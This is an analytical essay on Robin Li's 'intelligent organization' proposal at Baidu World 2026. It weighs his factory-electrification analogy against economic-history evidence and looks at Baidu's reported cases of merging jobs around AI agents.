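# Robin Li's "intelligent organization": Baidu's case for redesigning companies around AI

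## What did Robin Li say at Baidu World 2026?

Robin Li, co-founder and chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, opened Baidu World 2026 in Beijing on 12 November by presenting the "intelligent organization" (智能组织), a company designed around AI agents instead of today's hierarchy of fixed jobs. He offered the idea as an answer to a complaint he said many heads of companies share, that they spend more and more on AI but their revenue and profit do not rise with it. Li argued that this happens because these companies bought the technology but kept their old organization.

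Li co-founded Baidu in 2000 and built it on a search engine. That engine now answers billions of requests a day, according to the World Economic Forum's company profile, *Baidu*. Search advertising was still Baidu's main source of income in 2016, when Li began to turn the company toward AI. Today Baidu also designs AI chips, rents out computing power, trains its own Ernie models and runs driverless taxis. *Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips* (Fan, 2025), a China Daily article, calls Baidu World the company's "annual flagship tech event". Li uses it to launch products and to say where he thinks AI is going.

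### Agents, tokens and daily active agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps with limited human direction, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent preparing a monthly sales report might fetch the figures from a database, write a program to analyze them, find that one region is missing, fetch that region's figures, and save the finished report where the sales team can open it. At Create 2026, Baidu's developer conference in May, Li said that users will pay for AI's ability to get things done, no longer for its ability to think, according to TechNode (2026).

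A token is the unit of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for the use of their models, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Agents use many tokens because the model typically rereads its instructions, the relevant documents and the results so far at each step. An agent that takes twenty steps and reads 10,000 tokens at each one consumes 200,000 tokens, even if it produces only a single page. A company that moves from chatbots to agents can therefore expect a much larger bill, whether or not the output is useful. Sellers of computing power benefit from this increased use. Li told the November audience that agents had set off an explosion in demand for inference, the computing that runs a model after training, as 魏 and 鲁 (2026) reported for Beijing Business Today in *百度要建AI新工厂*.

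Li objects to measuring AI's success in tokens. He said in May that tokens measure input, and so reflect cost rather than value. He proposed using daily active agents (DAA) instead, Baidu's count of the AI agents that do work on a given day. He modeled it on "daily active users", which internet companies have long used to compare their audiences, and predicted that the world total could pass 10 billion. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026), he added that agents represent actual value.

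That last step is hasty, because a count of working agents still measures activity, even if it is closer to the work than a count of tokens. An agent that writes a report nobody reads counts as much as one that settles a customer's complaint, and a company can raise its number by dividing one agent's work among three.

### From the token bill to the factory

Li began his November speech with the executives' question. He said AI has not produced the expected economic benefit "because we only changed the motor" and did not redesign the factory. He was comparing AI to the arrival of electric power, when a factory owner could replace the steam engine with an electric motor and leave the rest of the building unchanged. *李彦宏：换AI新电机只是起点，重新设计新厂房才是分水岭* (乐天, 2026), a report for the technology news site Leidi, describes the new motor as only a starting point and the new factory as the watershed.

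Li said that using a few AI tools won't make a company more competitive overnight, and that companies shouldn't treat AI merely as a way for individuals to work faster. He said they have to bring agents and "digital employees" into the business itself, in areas such as sales, customer service, research and development, and operations, and redesign the organization around them.

Li also said that between 2016 and 2026, AI acquired a complete set of technical layers: chips, cloud computing, models and agents. In his account, energy lies upstream of these layers and organizational capability lies downstream. 东方财富网's *李彦宏：AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026), a dispatch from the STAR Market Daily, quotes him defining the latter as an AI-native system of organization, different from the prevailing *kecengzhi* (科层制). *Kecengzhi* is the sociological term for bureaucracy, in which ranked offices have fixed duties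 and instructions pass down a chain of command.

Li said that productivity will rise substantially and the economy will grow faster only when companies adopt a form of organization that matches AI's new abilities. This is a strong claim because it makes redesign a condition of any large gain, so a company that gained a great deal from AI while keeping its old structure would count against it. His evidence was Baidu's own record, mainly a rise in daily active agents inside the company from about 5,000 to 37,000 in a year.

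The executives' complaint has other possible explanations, and two of them came up at the same event. One came from Yang Yuanqing, the chairman and chief executive of the computer maker Lenovo, who joined Li on stage. *百度推出大模型交易所 助力企业更好使用AI* (2026), an article in the China Commercial Times (中国商报), reports that Yang said he had recently visited many of the world's 500 largest companies. He said they agreed that nobody should make return on investment the most important measure early in the life of a revolutionary technology, because nobody can yet foresee how much it will produce. He wanted companies to set an overall plan, with limits on what AI may do, and then encourage employees to experiment and use tokens freely.

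If Yang is right, profits may be flat in 2026 only because it is early, and we can learn little from them about whether the old organization is to blame. His view and Li's can both be true, since a redesign also takes years, but they would lead a finance director to different decisions. Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) lists Yang among the company's directors.

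The other explanation was Li's own. He said new models had appeared almost daily in the first nine months of 2026, and many buyers got them through resellers who took no responsibility for the quality or reliability of what they sold. Prices for the same model varied widely, and customers could not always tell whether a model was genuine. Li treated this as a separate problem, to be addressed by a marketplace called the Token Exchange (词元所) that tests models and rates their suppliers. But it also bears on the executives' question, because a company that overpays for a mislabeled model will spend more on tokens without result, and changing its job descriptions will not fix that.

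### The three principles

Li then set out what he called the "three principles of organizational evolution" (组织进化三原则). Most newspapers printed a short form of each principle, without the second half that states its purpose. 紫牛新闻's *如何让AI推进智能组织建设？* (2026), from a news service in Jiangsu province, gives both halves. Baidu's English-language announcement, Baidu (2026), gives the official English for the central term, "intelligent organization". The table shows the literal English and a plain meaning for each principle. The plain meaning follows a reporter's paraphrase in TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li says AI's next phase is the "intelligent organization"* (2026), not Li's own words.

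| Li's wording | Literal English | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 打破岗位边界，释放组织活力 | Break job boundaries, release the organization's vitality | Arrange work by task, across the lines between jobs |
| 沉淀隐性知识，构建组织智能 | Let tacit knowledge settle, build organizational intelligence | Record what employees know so that colleagues and AI agents can use it |
| 设计流程闭环，推动组织进化 | Design closed loops in workflows, drive the organization's evolution | Measure what each workflow produces and use the results to improve it |

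Li called the job the unit of the industrial age and the task the unit of the intelligent age, and he described the future organization as a network of tasks. He said jobs would not disappear but would converge on two kinds, the "builder," who creates things, and the "seller," who wins people's trust.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. Li's verb for dealing with it, 沉淀, describes sediment settling out of water, and Chinese managers use it for experience that stays in the company after the work is over. Li argued that experience held only in employees' heads is individual ability, and that it becomes the organization's intelligence when someone makes it explicit and puts it on a company platform.

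Li summarized the last principle as "measurable + Looping = continuous evolution". A loop is a workflow that is adjusted after each run based on its measured results. Given an objective measure, Li said, a company can have AI repeatedly work to improve the result, until the company consists of countless loops and is highly automated. The formula depends on having such a measure, which is much easier to find for the speed of a delivery than for the soundness of a decision whose consequences take two years to appear.

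These details come from the fullest report of the speech, *李彦宏首提"组织进化三原则"，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026), published by 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua. 紫牛新闻's *百度世界2026发布多项AI成果，李彦宏：AI下一幕是"智能组织"* (2026) appeared less than an hour later and matches it almost word for word. This suggests that both outlets worked from a text by Baidu, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the details. Xinhua states as a fact that Baidu's internal experience has provisionally verified the three principles, but 紫牛新闻 puts "according to the presentation" in front of the same sentence, which correctly attributes the claim to Baidu.

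The conference also did little to expose Li to questions. His main interview there was with a "digital human", a computer-generated presenter, rather than a reporter, as 李 (2026) remarked with some irony in *百度做AI，是"赶晚集"还是长期主义？* on the news site DoNews. Baidu's own video product generated the footage.

### What Li promised, and what Baidu sells

Li told companies to expect three opportunities from the change: asset-light operation (轻资产运营), a new competitive moat, and the chance to create and discover new markets. A moat is an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy, and Li said others cannot copy, poach or buy the know-how a company has stored on its own platform. This is plausible for poaching, since the record stays when an employee leaves. It is less obvious for copying, because explicit written instructions are generally easier to take than a skill in somebody's head.

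Xinhua's report names the other two opportunities without explaining them. Asset-light operation presumably means that a company whose agents do much of the work can grow with fewer employees and less fixed investment. It is unclear how redesign would open new markets.

Alongside the Token Exchange, Baidu presented a preview of its Ernie 5.5 Flash model, two more specialized models, upgrades to four agent products, a 1,024-chip computing cluster, a new schedule for its Kunlun chips and an expansion of its driverless taxi service. 财新网's *百度李彦宏：企业应围绕AI重新设计组织形态* (2026), from the business magazine Caixin, argues that Baidu stresses how AI will remake companies because it is promoting its AI agents and looking for users. Customers who accept Li's diagnosis will want agents throughout their business and a platform to store what their employees know, and Baidu sells both. The diagnosis may still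 be right, but the case for it has to rest on evidence from other sources.

### How the idea developed

At Baidu World 2026, Li returned to two phrases from the August 2016 conference. In 2016 he declared that the era of the mobile internet was over and that "the next act is artificial intelligence", according to a profile of him by 老编聊科技 (2026), *李彦宏，穿越"奥德赛时期"*. The theme of that conference was "AI is the new Electricity", according to a contributed column, DoNews' *百度世界2026，李彦宏讲了一件所有CEO都关注的事*. In 2026 he said that the next act was the intelligent organization, and that if AI was the new electricity, the intelligent organization was the new factory building.

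At Baidu World on 13 November 2025, Li urged companies to "internalize" AI, meaning to make it a native capability. Once they did, he said, intelligence would stop being a cost and become productivity. He gave companies three directions: replacing repetitive tasks, producing without limits on capacity, and going beyond the bounds of human understanding. As Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li* (2025) reports them, all three concern what the technology can do, not how a company should be structured. A contributed column published after the 2026 speech, 钛媒体's *李彦宏：不仅是预言家，还是先行者*, credits Li with already saying in 2025 that internalization happens first in the organization, but Pandaily's report includes no such statement.

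Li introduced the topic of organization at Create 2026 in May, under the heading of "self-evolution", a term he applied to agents, individuals and companies. He said agents would learn to check their results, correct their errors and improve, with less and less human help. Individuals would become "super-individuals", and one person with a fleet of agents could replace the team as a company's smallest productive unit. Companies would grow flatter, and each manager would oversee more people and spend more time agreeing goals and delegating authority than supervising. Li also said that the hardest part for companies was connecting their data, workflows and systems so that AI could work in a loop that someone can verify, rather than deploying the AI itself.

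The May speech already included the loop, though mainly as a property of agents, and the flatter company. The November speech added the storing of know-how and shifted the emphasis from the individual with many agents to the whole company. One person's experience now counted for little until the whole company could use it. He Junjie, Baidu's head of human resources, made the shift explicit at a side session of Baidu World. According to 紫牛新闻, he said that the benefits of AI had mostly stayed at the stage of "personal AI" over the past year, and that the question for companies now was how to make the organization's abilities visible and measurable.

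Li repeated the principles five days later, on 17 November, at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen, a meeting of business leaders from around the Pacific. The China Youth Daily reporter 李 (2026), in *亚太潮涌｜李彦宏：智能组织建设有三原则*, paraphrased them in milder terms. In this version, employees use AI to complete more tasks across job lines, their experience becomes a digital asset for the organization, and people and several agents together form a closed workflow in which data accumulates and performance improves. The paraphrase leaves out the idea that the task is replacing the job as the basic unit of the company, and it explicitly includes people in the workflow. Because the wording is the reporter's, it is unclear how far Li himself softened the idea for an international audience.

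In Shenzhen, Li said that Baidu's agents improve the scheduling of quayside cranes and the stowage of containers at the port of Qingdao, beyond what already efficient conventional algorithms had achieved. He also said that AI can use a retailer's own data to decide what to restock. In Li's own terms, both examples look like new motors in an old factory, because better software is doing a job that software already did or could easily take over. Nothing in the report indicates that the port or any shop had to reorganize first.

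## Does the history of factory electrification support Li's comparison?

The history of factory electrification supports half of Li's comparison. American factories switched from steam engines to electric motors between about 1880 and 1930. Owners who simply replaced the engine with a motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, when many factories had a new layout. The history gives much weaker support to the other half, Li's inference that AI is bringing low returns in 2026 for the same reason.

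Economists used the comparison long before Li did. The economic historian Paul David presented it to the American Economic Association in 1990, in a short paper called "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). According to the History News Network's account of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. David hoped this history would help economists understand why computers also seemed to have so little effect.

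### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) reconstructed the change from the reports of engineers and managers who lived through it. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned every machine. It drove line shafts, which were steel or iron rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts and from there to the machines. Other belts ran through holes in the ceilings to the floors above.

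Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the next step of the work took place at the other end of the room. Because of the shafts, owners also built their factories on several floors around the engine. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. Estimates from the time put the power needed just to turn them at between a third and three quarters of what the engine supplied. When the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

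Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. The early adopters belted a large motor to the existing shafts and changed nothing else. When an engineering professor visited a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, he found the motors in the basement next to the engines they had replaced. One of the motors drove 1,200 looms. The mill benefited because wires could bring cheap water power from a dam upriver. For a large plant without such a dam, steam often remained cheaper. Work on the mill floor went on as before, as in the factory Li described.

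Factories went through a long stage between the two steps in Li's version, the new motor and the new factory. In the 1890s, owners began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft, a system engineers called group drive. The General Electric works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive allowed a department to stop its machines while the others ran, and owners could put machines that did related work together. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very hard to drive by belts from one central shaft. Some owners were therefore redesigning their factories more than twenty years before the productivity boom of the 1920s.

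In the last stage, unit drive, each machine had its own motor and factories no longer needed shafts. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so workers spent less time carrying materials. Overhead cranes could move loads through space that belts had blocked. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that unit drive made it practical to build single-story factories with lighter walls, which no longer had to support the shafts.

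The energy savings hardly mattered, because energy was typically only 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost. Manufacturers cared more about output. In a summary of their reports from 1901, the gain was 20 or 30% in many cases, and sometimes more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, given at meetings of technical societies, and owners who were disappointed with their motors had less reason to report their results.

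Devine also assembled national figures for American manufacturing:

| Year | Share of machine power that was electric | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% in the following decade. Output per unit of capital had fallen for forty years and then rose by about half. This rise fits the redesign explanation well, since unit drive let manufacturers build lighter factories without shafts and get more use out of their machines. Electric motors already supplied half of all machine power by 1919, before most of the gain appeared.

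### How much of the boom came from redesign?

Economists usually measure such a boom by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. If output grows by 5% in a year and both labor and capital grow by 3%, TFP has grown by about 2%. David and Wright found that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

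Electrification was one such cause, and David and Wright say changes in the labor market were another. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s inflation-adjusted hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. This gave employers a strong reason to save labor, and they also hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. Ford's assembly-line methods spread in the same years. David and Wright attribute the size of the boom to these developments happening together.

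National figures cannot separate causes of this kind, so Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used state reports on 714 individual cotton mills in North Carolina. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Electrified mills had 12% higher total factor productivity (TFP) than the others. But well-managed mills may have electrified first, so Damron also tracked each mill over time and compared changes in mills that electrified with changes in mills that had not. In this stricter comparison, electrification raised TFP by 9% and output per worker by 10%.

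Damron then looked for the reason for the gain. The mills that electrified were no more likely to run night shifts, and they did not move to more valuable cloth and yarn. They installed more spindles and more power per worker, but this explained only a small part of the gain. Damron concluded that the mills must have rearranged their machines so that work flowed more efficiently. Consistent with this, mills that ran entirely on electricity produced considerably more per worker than mills that combined it with steam or water.

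This is the closest evidence there is for Li's comparison, but it is indirect. Damron had no floor plans and inferred reorganization by ruling out other explanations. The comparison between fully and partly electrified mills does not follow the same mills over time, so the better-managed mills may simply have been the ones that electrified fully. A fully electrified mill could also have kept its old shafts and turned them with one big motor. The 9% gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than the 20 or 30% that manufacturers had reported in 1901.

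Estimates of electricity's overall importance also differ. According to Damron, earlier studies credit it with between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing TFP from 1919 to 1929. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer examined almost the whole private economy from 1899 to 1941 in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2017). They estimated that four "great inventions", including electricity, together account for just under 40% of TFP growth, and they reject the view that electricity drove the rest indirectly. They argue that the main cause was an American system of innovation that favored "creative destruction", in which new firms and methods replace old ones.

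That explanation is awkward for Li, who was advising existing companies to redesign themselves. If much of the gain came from new firms replacing old ones, a manager can't assume that an established company will benefit as much from reorganizing. Devine also reports that electric utilities had less success with manufacturers who already generated their own power than with those putting up new buildings, because few owners would scrap equipment that still worked. Damron found smaller gains in established plants outside the cotton industry than in a comparison that included newly built ones.

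Even the usual account of a long delay is disputed. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) found that electricity raised output per worker quickly and that the gains lasted. Organizational changes also followed quickly and may have contributed to the gains. These findings support Li on the value of reorganization but weaken his picture of owners who buy the motor and then fail to rethink the factory. They could be reconciled with the national figures if most of the delay came before factories got electricity.

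### Computers and the productivity paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the productivity paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, as computers spread through offices and factories.

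David sorted the explanations into three groups: the gains might not show up in official statistics, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the gains might be real but slow to arrive because much else had to change first. He favored the third, arguing that a new technology of such wide use needs new equipment, skills, forms of organization, laws and habits, which usually take decades to put in place. He also warned that success was not certain, since companies can spend years on ways of working that they later abandon. All three explanations could apply to AI in 2026. Li's diagnosis is a narrow version of the third, in which organization is the only thing that still has to change.

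Economists call spending on such changes complementary investment. Two investments are complements when each makes the other more valuable. Suppose that computers alone would raise a firm's output by 2%, a reorganization alone by 1%, and both together by 8%. A firm that buys only the computers gets a quarter of the gain it would get from doing both, and its managers may reasonably conclude that computers are overrated.

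Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for this pattern in data on individual American firms. They found that computers, a reorganized workplace and new products or services were complements, meaning that computers were associated with higher productivity where firms had also made the other two changes. In the reorganized workplaces described in their 1999 working paper, line workers had broader jobs, teams managed themselves more, and employees lower in the hierarchy made more decisions.

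The broader jobs resemble Li's first principle, and the self-managing teams resemble the flatter company he described in May. This evidence supports him better than the factory story does, because it covers offices as well as workshops and involves information instead of mechanical power. But firms chose whether to reorganize, and good managers may have been more likely both to reorganize and to use computers well. Productivity was also a side issue in the paper, which is mainly about the demand for skilled workers, as *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* points out. The firms that combined computers with reorganization employed more skilled labor, so a company that copies their structure without such workers may not get their results.

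### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment can also make a company look worse while it is improving. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this effect. When a company develops new processes or retrains its staff, it creates something of lasting value that national accounts mostly leave out. Statisticians count the cost of this work but not what it produces, so they underestimate productivity growth in the early years of a technology. Later they count the benefits but not the asset behind them, and overestimate growth. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, like the letter J.

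Suppose a company has 100 employees, each of whom produces goods worth $100,000 a year. For one year, the company takes ten of them off production to redesign how it works. The following year they return, and the new way of working raises everyone's output by 3%.

| | Employees in production | Measured output | Uncounted redesign work, valued at cost | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
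| Before | 100 | $10.0 million | $0 | $100,000 |
| Redesign year | 90 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| Year after | 100 | $10.3 million | $0 | $103,000 |

In the redesign year, measured output per employee falls by 10%. If we value the new way of working at what the ten employees would otherwise have produced, total output does not fall. The following year, measured productivity rises by 14%, but the company is only 3% more productive than it was before the redesign. That 3% is the return on a $1 million asset, but it looks free in the statistics because the asset was never recorded. At $300,000 a year, the company needs more than three years to recover the cost.

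Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that US total factor productivity (TFP) at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if hidden investments connected with computer hardware and software were counted. In the working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) found the effect mainly in software. They found that AI's effect was small at that time but growing.

The J-curve partly supports Li's case because it explains how spending on a useful technology can coincide with flat or falling results. But it doesn't fit his diagnosis very well. He blames poor results on a failure to redesign, whereas in the example, profit falls because the company is redesigning and pays 100 salaries while only 90 people make anything to sell. An executive who follows Li's advice should therefore expect results to get worse for a while.

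The dip also doesn't show that the redesign is any good. If the ten employees had spent their year on a plan that the company then threw away, output would have fallen by the same 10%. Only output in later years can show whether the redesign was worth the time, so a company needs to decide in advance what improvement it expects and when. Otherwise its managers can defend any failed project by claiming that it is still at the bottom of the J-curve.

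### Where the comparison breaks down

Li blames the delay on the old factory building, but many owners had good reasons to keep it. In 1909 most electrified plants still depended on their own generators, which powered 64% of the motor capacity in manufacturing. The real price of electricity from utilities fell substantially only after 1914–1917. Damron found that even then, factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than those more than 70 kilometers away. Corporations were also more likely to electrify than businesses with one owner or a few partners, probably because they could raise more capital.

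Toolmakers had also designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for individual motors. Direct-current motors let an operator vary a machine's speed, but they were expensive and needed more attention. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler, but ran well at only one speed. Unit drive also often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

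So a complete redesign could well have been a mistake for a factory owner in 1905. It might also be a mistake for some companies in 2026 that have bought AI tools and kept their structure. These companies may be slow to see what AI makes possible, as Li believes, or they may be sensibly waiting until agents are cheap and reliable enough to build a company around. The two kinds look alike from the outside, and the history of factory electrification doesn't show how to tell them apart.

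AI is also changing far faster than electric motors did, as Li's own remark about the stream of new models suggests. An owner who laid out a plant for unit drive in the 1920s could expect motors to do much the same job for the life of the building. Old arrangements lasted too, and a shoe factory in Maine turned its line shafts with electric motors until 1962. By contrast, if a company has an employee check every step of an agent's work because current agents make too many mistakes, that check may be unnecessary a year later, and the company will have to redesign the process again. However, changing duties and software is much cheaper than putting up a new building, so the delay could be far shorter than it was with electricity.

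Waiting can also have advantages, which David and Wright explain by noting that a latecomer can adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Britain built most of its national power grid only between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. But TFP in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that differences in schooling and management were part of the reason.

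Baidu's commercial interest in redesign has a precedent too. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Its engineers knew that a motor would not raise a factory's output unless somebody applied it intelligently, and their advice was sound even though its purpose was to sell electricity. But the utility took on part of the risk, since a manufacturer who saw no benefit had not paid for the motors.

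David and Wright, who compared computers to electricity, thought the history could support an argument that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not a prediction that a boom must follow. The same limit applies to Li's comparison. Electrification took decades to produce large gains, so AI could still succeed despite flat profits in 2026. But flat profits are not evidence that it will, because a technology that never produces gains also starts with flat profits. Cheap power, better machines and higher wages all contributed to the gains of the 1920s, so we cannot infer from the earlier delay that organization is what is holding companies back now.

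Even an owner who knew that redesign was necessary would not have known which design to choose. In the 1890s most engineers recommended individual motors only for the largest machines. Group drive remained a major system through the First World War, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending it for many uses. An owner who took the experts' advice in 1895 would have reorganized the factory around the short shafts of group drive, but the next generation of factories had no shafts.

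## Can companies organize work by task instead of by job?

Companies can broaden jobs so that one person or a small team handles a piece of work from start to finish, which can make delivery considerably faster. There is far less evidence that a whole company can run as a network of tasks, with groups that form around a goal and disband once they reach it. Li's principle of breaking job boundaries covers both ideas, but Baidu's cases are mostly examples of broader jobs.

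### How a task network would work

Job boundaries determine which tasks belong to which position, so work that needs both design and testing passes from a designer to a tester. *AI 时代，公司的「新厂房」长什么样？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, calls this structure "solid" because it divides work by department and title. It calls Li's alternative "liquid" because people and agents gather around a goal and then disperse.

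*AI时代组织如何进化？李彦宏给出答案* (2026), a contributed column in DoNews, explains that a company would first decide what result it wants, then which steps to give to agents and which need human judgment. Suppose customers of an online shoe shop return one model of boot far more often than the others, and the shop's director sets a goal of halving those returns within six weeks. The goal breaks down into finding out why customers send the boots back, correcting the size guide, and getting the manufacturer to change the fit.

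An AI agent reads 3,000 return notes and finds that most are complaints about a narrow toe. A customer service employee who used to sell shoes checks the finding and rewrites the size guide, although neither task is in her job description. A buyer negotiates with the manufacturer. Once returns fall, the group breaks up and its members join other groups, leaving a record of what they learned for colleagues to use.

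The shop still needs someone to choose the goal, take responsibility for missing it, and decide what happens when two groups want the same buyer. In an ordinary company, the buyer's manager settles such conflicts. Reports of Li's speech don't explain who would settle them in a task network, or who would appraise and promote an employee whose groups keep dissolving.

### What handovers cost

Much of the case for organizing by task rests on the time work spends waiting between people. In a hypothetical example, a customer requests a new feature in an app. An analyst, a product manager, a designer, a programmer and a tester work on it in turn, for a total of two days. Each of the four handovers adds two days because the next person is busy with something else, so the customer waits ten days.

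| | Days of work | Days of waiting | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 2 | 8 | 10 days |
| Five specialists working twice as fast | 1 | 8 | 9 days |
| No handovers, same speed | 2 | 0 | 2 days |
| One generalist working half as fast | 4 | 0 | 4 days |

If the company gives all five an AI tool that doubles their speed, it saves one day. The employees can truthfully report that they work twice as fast, but the customer hardly notices. Removing the handovers saves eight days even if nobody works any faster. This is a small-scale example of Li's argument about the motor and the factory, which explains well how individual gains can fail to improve a company's results.

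The last row is closer to what would happen in practice, since one person doing five jobs will probably be slower at most of them. Delivery still takes only four days. But while the request waited, the specialists were working on other requests. In ten days, five specialists have 50 working days between them, enough for 25 requests at two days each. Five generalists who take four days per request finish only 12 or 13. Customers get each feature sooner but get about half as many, so a company has to look at both delivery time and output per person before it decides that a redesign has worked.

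Some handovers also serve as checks. A tester who didn't write the program comes to it without the programmer's assumptions, and many finance departments don't let the employee who orders a payment approve it. If one person takes over all five roles, the company loses these checks unless it replaces them.

### What Baidu says it has done

Baidu's closest match to this example is its digital-human unit, which makes computer-generated presenters. The unit merged its product, research and development, design, and testing jobs into a single role called Builder. Each Builder uses an in-house agent called BiuBiuAgent to carry a request from analysis to testing. A contributed column by 钛媒体 says that a new graduate delivered one complete request in a day, where the old system needed five roles and at least ten days. To match that speedup in the invented example, a person would have to avoid every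 handover and work twice as fast as before.

The unit's averages are less dramatic. According to 爱范儿, it completed 564 rounds of product development in the third quarter of 2026. Output per product and development employee rose by 125.3%, and delivery time fell by 28.8%. If the unit had gained mainly by removing handovers, we would expect delivery time to fall sharply and output per person to change much less. A 28.8% cut would shorten the ten days in the example to about seven, so most of the waiting would remain. Faster work probably explains more of the unit's gain, or the unit may have started dividing its work into smaller rounds.

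The DoNews column also reports that "six or more" requests were each handled by one employee through the whole process. If a request is roughly comparable to a round of development, six is about 1% of the quarter's total, so the new graduate's one-day delivery may be one of a handful of such cases.

The unit's history also makes comparison over time difficult. Baidu made it a separate department only in June, according to *百度成立数字人创新业务部* (魏, 2026), a report in Beijing Business Today. The third quarter was its first full quarter in that form, so an earlier baseline would describe a differently organized group. The reported figures also cover speed and volume but not defects, which matter here because the unit combined testing and programming in one role.

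Yijian, a group of about 100 people who develop computer vision products, started smaller. According to 紫牛新闻, three people working with agents produced a first version of a system in two weeks, then deployed and tested it within a month. Once they connected it to real business data, the team's overall efficiency rose by 60 to 70%, and customers got responses to their requests in days instead of about a month. Baidu does not define efficiency here. A company is also likely to choose capable and willing people for its first pilot, and three people need little coordination with or without AI, so we can't infer from this result how the rest of the group would do.

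紫牛新闻 reports an even smaller team in Baidu's driverless car business, where two people did in one month what a traditional team of ten would have done in about three. That cuts the work from about 30 person-months to two, roughly a fifteenfold gain, yet Baidu puts the improvement in development efficiency at about eightfold. The two figures may measure different things, but 紫牛新闻 doesn't explain what Baidu's figure measures.

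The third of Baidu's main cases is the forward-deployed engineer, one person who learns a customer's business, installs the system there and feeds changes back into the product. Baidu's cloud business used to divide this work among sales and solutions staff who knew the industry, a delivery team that installed the system, and developers at headquarters who collected feedback. Baidu says engineers who combine the three roles have delivered more than 100 uses of AI in industries including finance, energy, manufacturing and government.

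The 钛媒体 column claims that no executive planned this role, and that frontline staff discovered with AI's help that they could do all three parts. But the American software company Palantir had made the job well known years earlier, so Baidu's staff had a model to follow. The column also reports that Microsoft has spent $2.5 billion to assemble about 6,000 such engineers, who work inside customers' companies and redesign their processes. If that figure is right, Microsoft spent more than $400,000 per engineer. People who understand an industry, can install software and can influence the product are hard to find, so hiring thousands of them is expensive.

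The forward-deployed engineer is a broader job, but it is still a job with a title and permanent duties. The same is true of the Builders in the digital-human unit. None of these cases involves a group that formed for one goal and then dissolved. Baidu has also continued to reorganize by department. 红星资本局's *百度李彦宏最新判断：人工智能的下一幕是智能组织* (2026) reports that in late October, Baidu's cloud division moved one department's businesses into two others and a service center. This simplified the structure but left employees in departments.

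Another Baidu team shortened its handovers mainly by improving what one specialist passes to the next. The team behind Dazi, Baidu's general-purpose agent, still has product managers, designers and developers, according to DoNews. A product manager describes the situation and decides on a direction. The agent then analyzes the request, builds a realistic prototype and drafts a plan, which the designer adjusts. The developer receives the prototype and a written specification, and the team checks the finished product against its standards. Getting from analysis to a finished plan now takes two days instead of seven. Developers spend less time working out what the product manager meant, but development remains a separate step. The team has also merged some jobs. One member, who was researching quantum computing six months earlier, told the conference how he combines product, development and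 project management work, according to the 钛媒体 column.

### Why companies have jobs and layers

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of bureaucracy in "Economy and Society", published shortly after his death in 1920. Weber's officials have fixed duties, a chain of command and formal qualifications. They follow written rules, keep records, hold lasting posts and can expect a career. Weber thought bureaucracy had spread because it was more precise, consistent and predictable than earlier forms of organization. For example, a citizen who applies for a permit should get the same answer from any official.

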